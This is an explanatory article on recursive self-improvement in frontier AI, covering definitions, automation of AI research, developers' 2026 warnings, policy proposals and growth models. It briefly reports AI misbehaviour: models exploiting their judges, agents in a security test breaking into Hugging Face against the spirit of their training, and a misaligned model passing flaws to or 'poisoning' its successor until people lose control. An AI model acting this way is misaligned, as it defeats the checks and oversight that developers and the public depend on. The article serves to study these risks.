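# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI, and whether staged, safeguarded release can manage it

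## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve the process that builds AI systems, so that each generation helps make the next. A model that writes some of the software for training its successor already takes part in RSI. In the extreme case, a model would design and train its successor with nobody directing the work. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but it became a practical matter only in the 2020s, when AI companies began to hand much of their engineering to their models. In 2026, some of those companies warned that the process could advance faster than people can control it.

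Writers define recursive self-improvement (RSI) both broadly and narrowly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines it as any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the better systems that result help still more. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term only for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. RSI has begun by the first definition but not by the second, though both publications describe much the same facts. The broad definition is more useful for judging policy, because most of what a company or a government can still decide concerns the stages before full autonomy. Full RSI here means that an AI designs and trains its successor without human direction.

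The word "self" is slightly misleading, because no single program has to operate on its own workings. Genewein and colleagues use the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself. This year's model helps engineers build next year's, and the line of models improves, along with the company's code, data and methods.

### Four uses of the phrase

In its oldest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that a program rewrites its own code, though this does not guarantee that the program gets better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which begins with programs such as polymorphic viruses that alter their code without getting better at anything. In weak RSI, a system improves within a fixed framework. For example, neural architecture search tries many network designs and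 keeps the best, but the gains shrink because the search method never changes. In strong RSI, a system improves its ability to improve. An example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change helps. It would need complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. No deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

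The phrase also covers AI that speeds up human researchers. For example, an engineer might finish sooner by asking a chatbot why a program fails or having it draft a function. This helps improve the next model through the work of people, who still choose the tasks, do most of them and check what the AI does. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that some observers find this no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

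Further along, AI does most of the work under human direction. A researcher states a goal in a sentence or two. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a computer to carry out a task over many steps, write the programs, run the experiments and report back. The researcher corrects their course and approves the result. In full RSI, AI does all of this without the researcher.

Those last two cases differ largely in who decides that a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers partly by that question. In some systems a person reviews each change. In others an automatic signal, such as software tests, scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems that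 people still audit. But the survey could cover only what companies publish, so it is a poor guide to the most advanced practice.

### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is among the most capable models at the time. It is built around a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in two main stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the network can predict, and so in effect compress, enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant. Running a model means using the trained network, normally with its weights fixed.

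AI developers use compute, or computing power, to train models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition result has fallen about threefold a year since then. A better training method therefore has much the same effect as a larger data centre, so research done entirely in software can matter a great deal.

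That research runs in a cycle. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make its models better at mathematics. The team first has to decide whether the idea is worth the compute needed to test it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, sometimes beating human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than finding one worth testing, and in mid-2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

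The team then designs the experiment by deciding which mixes to compare, how large the test models should be, and what would count as a win. Next, someone writes the programs that prepare the data and run the comparison. AI replaces people most readily at this step. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than idea generation, and so far they have been right.

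Next the team trains a small model on each mix. Most of the work at this stage is keeping many machines busy and noticing when a run goes wrong. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this. Anthropic has since described one case, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. The same job would normally take two to three days.

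To evaluate the results, the team tests the small models and works out what the scores mean. Language models already do much of the grading. Toner and colleagues describe companies using them as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. But a model in training can learn to exploit its judge instead of getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues argue that the judge's reliability limits every kind of self-improvement, which works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

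If the new mix performs better, and still does at larger scale, it goes into the recipe for the next frontier model. AI can also make the training material. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for the reinforcement learning of future models, far more than he could have made alone. The cycle is recursive because the new model is then used in the next round, where it does this work better than the old one did. The cycle doesn't include raising money, buying chips or managing buildings, so a company could in principle automate the whole cycle and still need people for those tasks.

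Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment, as Toner and colleagues found. In a staged release, the company first gives the model to a few outside users, or releases it with limits, and widens access as evidence and safeguards improve. But recursive self-improvement depends on internal use, so a company can withhold a model from every customer and still use it to build the next one. The model's alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching, therefore matters as soon as the company starts using it.

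### From Good's machine to agents that run code

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

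The argument makes it plausible that a better machine would follow, but leaves open how much better, how soon and with what resources. It also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, addressed these gaps in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He recast the explosion as a matter of returns on reinvestment, asking how much a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He presented this as an open problem. In a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reaching human-level AI looks much harder than going from there to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so the final stage might be fast.

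These writers often had a single AI in mind. *Intelligence explosion*, an old entry in the LessWrong Wiki, describes a machine of nearly human-level intelligence that uses enormous computing power to compare hundreds of alternative designs for its own workings, and then makes a sudden, large gain in ability.

Development in the 2020s was more gradual and involved a lot of ordinary software work. Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand until 2023, when they could start asking a chatbot for a short piece and copying it into their editor. Agents that edited and ran code themselves arrived in 2025, and by 2026 agents were delegating hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each engineer added stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it.

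Running the code probably makes such a difference because it shows the model whether its answer was right. Chen and colleagues review evidence that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can even make it worse. When a model runs a program that fails, it gets an error message or a failed test and can try again.

The same step turns a model into an agent, which Chen and colleagues define as a model running in a loop with tools and memory rather than answering once. Engineers call the standing instructions, tools, stored notes and connecting code around the model a harness. An agent can read and edit its harness, which is the most concrete present-day form of the program that rewrites itself.

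### Why there may be no starting point

Models take over AI research tasks at different times and each task gradually, so a research cycle has no clear starting point like the one in Good's intelligence explosion, the first machine to surpass every human intellectually. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of American occupations, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how automated each one is on a scale from 0 to 5.

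| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions, join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
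| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, admits that the ratings are subjective. A list of human tasks would also miss an AI that made progress by a route people never use. Still, the scale gives people on different sides something to argue about. In September 2026, Anthropic said AI led about 26% of its research and development work, according to *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026). Scribner also reports that critics see such milestones mainly as the automation of coding.

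Full RSI would require a 5 on every task that the next model depends on, but Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would by then be giving researchers a substantial boost. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades systems by how much they speed up research labour. Its "3x AIs" resemble a fairly junior engineer who knows a great deal and works very fast, and they help partly by collaborating closely with people. A laboratory where many people work with AI could therefore be further into the feedback loop than one where an AI does research alone but poorly.

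*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a sharp boundary at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability raises productivity just enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. Past that point, a ratio written R<sub>AI</sub> exceeds 1, and gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Because the ratio describes a whole research system, it cannot be measured by testing one model's intelligence. Existing evaluations do not yet measure how much a gain in AI research ability contributes to later gains, so a company could cross the boundary without knowing.

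Human direction also comes in degrees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A person can be formally in charge of work that nobody has read, so Kaplan's aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" depends on how much human involvement counts as oversight. Companies have begun to publish measures of both automation and oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has established what value of any of these measures would indicate excessive risk.

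## Why developers single it out as a danger

Senior people at some of the companies that publish figures on automated research, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, have also warned about where it leads. Their warnings became more urgent between May and September 2026. Most of their reasons apply even if AI only speeds up research a great deal while people still direct it. The main concern that depends on full RSI is that small flaws will build up as each model designs the next.

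### Who has warned

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most specific forecast. In *Automating AI Research* (4 May 2026), he gave a better than 60% chance of full RSI by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027.

From public test results, Clark concluded that AI could already do much and perhaps all of the engineering in AI development. He argued that the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, which takes more persistence than originality. He chose 2028 over 2027 for his forecast because he thought research also needs some creativity, and as of May he had not seen AI show much of it. If 2028 passes without full RSI, he expects to conclude that the current technology has a basic flaw that only human invention can fix. He was forecasting that a model would be able to train its successor, not that an intelligence explosion would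 follow, since the successor might be only slightly better or take just as long to build.

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro. It describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. They thought this unlikely, since no ability they could measure had yet levelled off. In the second, AI does most of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people can do what once took 10,000 or more. They thought the world was probably heading there. In the third, full RSI, the pace depends on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. They were least certain how alignment would turn out in that case.

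The September warnings were blunter. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's internal results made him strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences, and he thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Another OpenAI post, quoted in Fortune (2026), was more reassuring: "People still set our research priorities".

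Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought companies should pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all", and called on them to slow down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) argues that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Pachocki and Clark are among the white paper's 22 co-authors, as are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and notes that diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could each hold progress back.

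Two other authors hold senior posts at large AI developers. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took part. The other is Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also Meta's vice president of AI research. But all the authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, so the paper does not commit either company to its views. Two Meta researchers, Weston and Foerster (2025), had already called self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and proposed that companies build AI to do research together with people.

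The white paper lists no author affiliations with Google DeepMind or xAI. Clark judged Google DeepMind the most cautious of the three leading laboratories about automating research, and quoted its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible".

### Less time to respond, and more to respond to

If AI compresses years of research into months, dangerous abilities will appear years sooner, while legislatures, courts and health services will still need about as long to respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

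In the white paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that the computers can generate in a day by the about 500,000 that a model produces on tasks that take a researcher up to one working day. The estimate assumes models with expert-level research skills that cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves out the compute that the AI researchers would need for their experiments.

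They also calculate how fast progress might become once AI does all the research. If returns to research stayed as high as past data suggest, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. A far smaller speed-up would already strain lawmaking, so the worry about time doesn't depend on full recursive self-improvement.

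The worry is stronger for some dangers than for others. In computer security, defenders can use AI too, so defence might keep pace with attack. Defence is harder in biology because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Anthropic pointed out that faster research wouldn't speed up everything else. More intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", and it can't show what a drug does over decades of use. Slow factories and trials would delay some harms as well as many benefits. But waiting for elections is also part of why institutions would fall behind, so the point is reassuring only about dangers that depend on slow physical work.

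Several dangers could also arrive together, because better AI research produces models that are better at many things, including hacking and biology. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was expressing a worry rather than a calculated estimate, and it assumes that capabilities keep accelerating.

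The danger also depends on whether capabilities or safeguards come first. Chan and colleagues note that models that can help with biological attacks might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. This could happen even if people still directed every research project.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Today's models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. If a model with such a flaw helps design and train its successor, it may pass the flaw on or make it worse, and the successor may do the same. Anthropic warned that misalignment could become more frequent and less understood this way, until people lose control. A misaligned model might also "poison" the development of its successor, in the white paper's wording.

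Clark illustrated the problem with compound arithmetic. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate, and each new generation keeps 99.9% of the previous generation's accuracy, then accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

This calculation makes the strong assumptions that alignment can be measured as a single percentage, which nobody can do, and that errors accumulate with no one correcting them. So far people have corrected at least some. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A frontier training run can also take three months or more, and at that pace 50 generations would take more than twelve years. The result is more worrying if AI shortens the cycle or if each generation loses more accuracy. With a 1% loss per generation, accuracy would fall to about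 60% after 50 generations.

An inherited flaw is most likely to go unnoticed under full RSI. People have a chance to catch one as long as they examine each model before it helps build the next. They lose much of that chance if they approve work they haven't read, so heavy automation under nominal human direction carries part of the same risk.

Pachocki also gave reasons to doubt that correction will stay easy. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run because smarter models will face situations less and less like their training.

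Developers mostly rely on two methods of alignment training. In one, a grader, usually another AI, judges the model's actions against written principles, and good conduct is rewarded. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face refrained from manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. In the other method, developers train the model on text that encourages good conduct. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

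### Work that people no longer understand

Someone has to notice a flaw before anyone can correct it. Pachocki wrote that AI is "grown more than designed". Training produces a system that nobody can fully describe. Developers study it by experiment, and large training runs sometimes surprise them. They have no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to new situations, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to find one soon without the help of more powerful AI. In the meantime, OpenAI mainly relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out, a method that is becoming less dependable.

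Automated research could widen this gap. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. Clark adds that if AI sets more of the research agenda for its own training, the methods might change substantially, and people would have no good intuitions about the consequences.

People can start to lose track of their work long before full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic quotes one employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". AI might help by checking and explaining its own work, and companies already use it that way, but the white paper describes making such oversight reliable as an unsolved problem.

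### Power for whoever leads

A company that keeps its best model for itself can use it to build a better one, while its rivals work with weaker tools. If that advantage compounds, a small lead could become very large, and the same applies to governments. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

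They describe how a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. That prospect alone might tempt its rivals to attack first. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people, which could make it easier for someone to seize power.

All of this depends on the lead lasting. Rivals may make the same discoveries, or learn of them through leaks and staff who change jobs, and the white paper accepts that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. Strong acceleration would be enough to create the lead, because a company whose staff worked many times faster than its rivals' could pull ahead. Full RSI would remove another safeguard by taking people out of the research, where they can refuse to continue or tell outsiders what is happening.

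### What the white paper asks of governments

Because events could outpace ordinary lawmaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They start with information, since companies first use these models internally, where outsiders can't see them. Governments could require companies to report:

- how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving;
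- how research spending divides among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers;
- where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and what incidents occur.

Independent evaluators could also test models before internal deployment, or work inside a company as American bank and nuclear inspectors do. Companies at the frontier of automated research would have the strictest duties.

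Governments would also need ways to slow the process. They might make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how fast capabilities can rise. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research jobs, and certain systems might have to run on networks disconnected from the internet. The white paper recommends that countries share incident reports and develop ways to verify agreements. Governments should also make clear whether they would try to deter another country from scaling up automated research, so that nobody starts a conflict by misjudging them.

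The remaining proposals concern adaptation and include emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, legal limits on governments' own use of AI, and better medical defences against biological attack. Citizens and civil society would get timely access to AI that could help them detect and contest unlawful uses.

Some of these powers could concentrate power further. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one, and that delay has its own drawbacks. They don't say what level of automation should trigger each measure. They also concede that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, which makes it hard to write a rule that takes effect when one starts.

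### How widely researchers share the concern

Many researchers were worried before the warnings of 2026. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 of the interviews, people worried that it would amplify the other risks, and in 17 they worried that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power.

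The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, and those who found the subject far-fetched may have been more likely to decline. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The rest came from relevant workshops and publications, though the team also looked for people with contrary views.

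The counts are also rough. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude classified people's positions on several questions. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for internal use. On the narrower question of what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research, half of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected the models to stay internal.

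Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as getting AI to produce original ideas. Interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, but only two clearly dismissed RSI.

Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. They also work for businesses that have to impress investors, and some joined because they already believed in rapid progress. Academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and they had professional reasons for caution too. One PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

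Academics still disagreed a year later. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said people had for years used models to help build the next ones. Experiments in which AI models trained and improved other systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thought companies were now much closer to such leaps. He called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

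### Why the companies continue

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this didn't make speeding up the whole field the right collective choice. Each company may therefore have a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

The companies also expect large benefits. According to the white paper, an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark said that AI might produce abundance in many sciences at once, but that today's institutions have only "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. The benefits, like the dangers, therefore depend partly on how fast institutions can move.

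The most relevant benefit is automated safety research, because it might reduce the danger that RSI creates. Anthropic tested the idea on the problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

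Many safety problems have no such scoring rules. Pachocki acknowledges that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, which suggests that automation might advance capabilities faster than alignment. He still hopes to direct more of the automated research at alignment. OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, for example, but gives priority to RSI and automated alignment research. He also points out that earlier safety methods, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, came out of work on more capable models.

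Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need capable, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure and stop rogue agents, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The argument works only if the defending models are trustworthy, and faster development makes that harder to check. Weston and Foerster want to avoid the problem by training AI to work with human researchers, from the first idea to the experiment. They expect this to be safer and easier than self-improvement.

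### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the warnings are mainly good for business. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic published its June essay days after confidentially filing to go public, and not long after a funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down. He thought the growing share of AI-written code showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated its systems' abilities.

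Journalists raised similar doubts. Quartz read an earlier warning by Amodei partly as a positioning statement, and Axios called Anthropic's research agenda on RSI "a positioning play" that supported its image as the responsible laboratory. Clark replied that the company's aim had always been to "tell the whole story", including the benefits. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks and supporting regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself). These replies describe the company's intentions, which outsiders can't verify.

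The history of the concern is better evidence. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that a White House security memorandum and the European Union's AI Act both highlighted AI that builds better AI. The 2025 interviews also came before Anthropic's filing. Some who give warnings have little obvious interest in a company's share price. Hinton has left Google, and in September he called a 10% risk of human extinction "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, said that month that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

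Even so, the white paper is not fully independent, because several of its authors work for AI companies and some of its most striking figures come from Anthropic. But its recommendations seem unlikely to be a bid for favourable rules, since they would place the heaviest duties on frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Strict rules could still protect those companies later if new competitors couldn't afford to comply.

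A company can also profit from a true warning. The charge of self-interest is strongest where outsiders have to take a company's word, as with the internal results behind Pachocki's expectation of RSI. It is much weaker against the comparison of viruses with vaccines, which anyone can assess without inside access.

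## Estimating whether the feedback would speed up or die out

Economists' models of research show that the feedback could die out rather than set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow from machines able to design better machines. Better AI adds research labour, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger. Their estimate is rough because companies keep most of the necessary data private.

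### A simple growth model

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that *A* doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same level of capability. Let *E* stand for research effort, roughly the number of researchers, human or AI, multiplied by how fast they work. A standard model of innovation from the economist Charles Jones links the two:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

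The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time *A* doubles.

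While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. If efficiency gains apply to running models as well as training them, doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, while the harder problems divide it by 2<sup>β</sup>. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the previous one.

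Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make algorithms 1,024 times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on λ.

| λ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

Progress speeds up in the first case, continues at a steady exponential rate in the second and slows down in the third. But even the third brings a thousandfold gain in about ten years. Feedback that "dies out" in this sense could still change AI a great deal, though governments and companies would have more time to respond.

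The time for each doubling depends only on the gap between λ and β, so ten doublings also take 35 months with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. The result therefore doesn't require a λ of 1.2, which may look too high because it means that doubling the effort more than doubles the rate of progress.

Taken literally, the fastest case has doublings that shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 46 months, which is absurd. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, and note that frictions in finite systems typically slow it long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

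The model becomes implausible well before month 46. After about two years, a doubling takes three months, no longer than a frontier training run can take today, so efficiency would double again before developers had finished training a model with the last set of improvements. The model also keeps λ and β constant while efficiency rises a thousandfold, although nobody has observed research under such conditions. It is more useful for showing whether progress would speed up or slow down than for predicting dates.

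### Work that stays slow

The simple model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If it can't, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup, as described by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 hours, but the rest still takes 10. The whole project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so it would be only ten times faster.

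A company that required people to review important decisions would therefore limit its own speed. If the review took 10% of the original working time, research could never go more than ten times as fast. This limit could be useful to a company that wanted to keep people involved, but it would also pressure the reviewers to hurry.

The maximum speed-up rises as AI takes over more of the work, from tenfold when the slow part is 10% of the work to a hundredfold when it is 1%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a growth model where better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Whether research speeds up depends partly on how quickly the last human tasks disappear. The last few matter most because by then they take up most of the remaining time.

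### Experiments that need compute

Even a very large number of AI researchers would have to test their ideas with experiments, which use the same scarce chips as everything else. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Under this formula, ten times the labour with no extra compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

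This constraint reverses the result of the worked example. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective effort by only 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.5. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, progress slows instead of speeding up, and ten doublings take about 18 years instead of three.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to estimate how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace at which capabilities improve. Capabilities also depend on training compute, so if that grows no faster than before, efficiency must grow perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. She raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

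Cotra was interpreting evidence that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli interprets the same evidence differently, arguing that AI itself explains less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. If he is right, limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow the feedback.

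The larger disagreement is about whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, which they might do by designing better experiments, running fewer of them or learning more from small ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula assumes a value of exactly 1. Above 1, extra AI labour can largely make up for fixed compute, and the original condition, λ greater than β, applies again. Below 1, the lack of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible.

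Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

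The result changed when they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one news report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem because their estimate depends on that number. They also pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. And they assumed AI contributed no research labour before 2025,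 so their results provide little evidence about how well AI researchers would cope with scarce compute.

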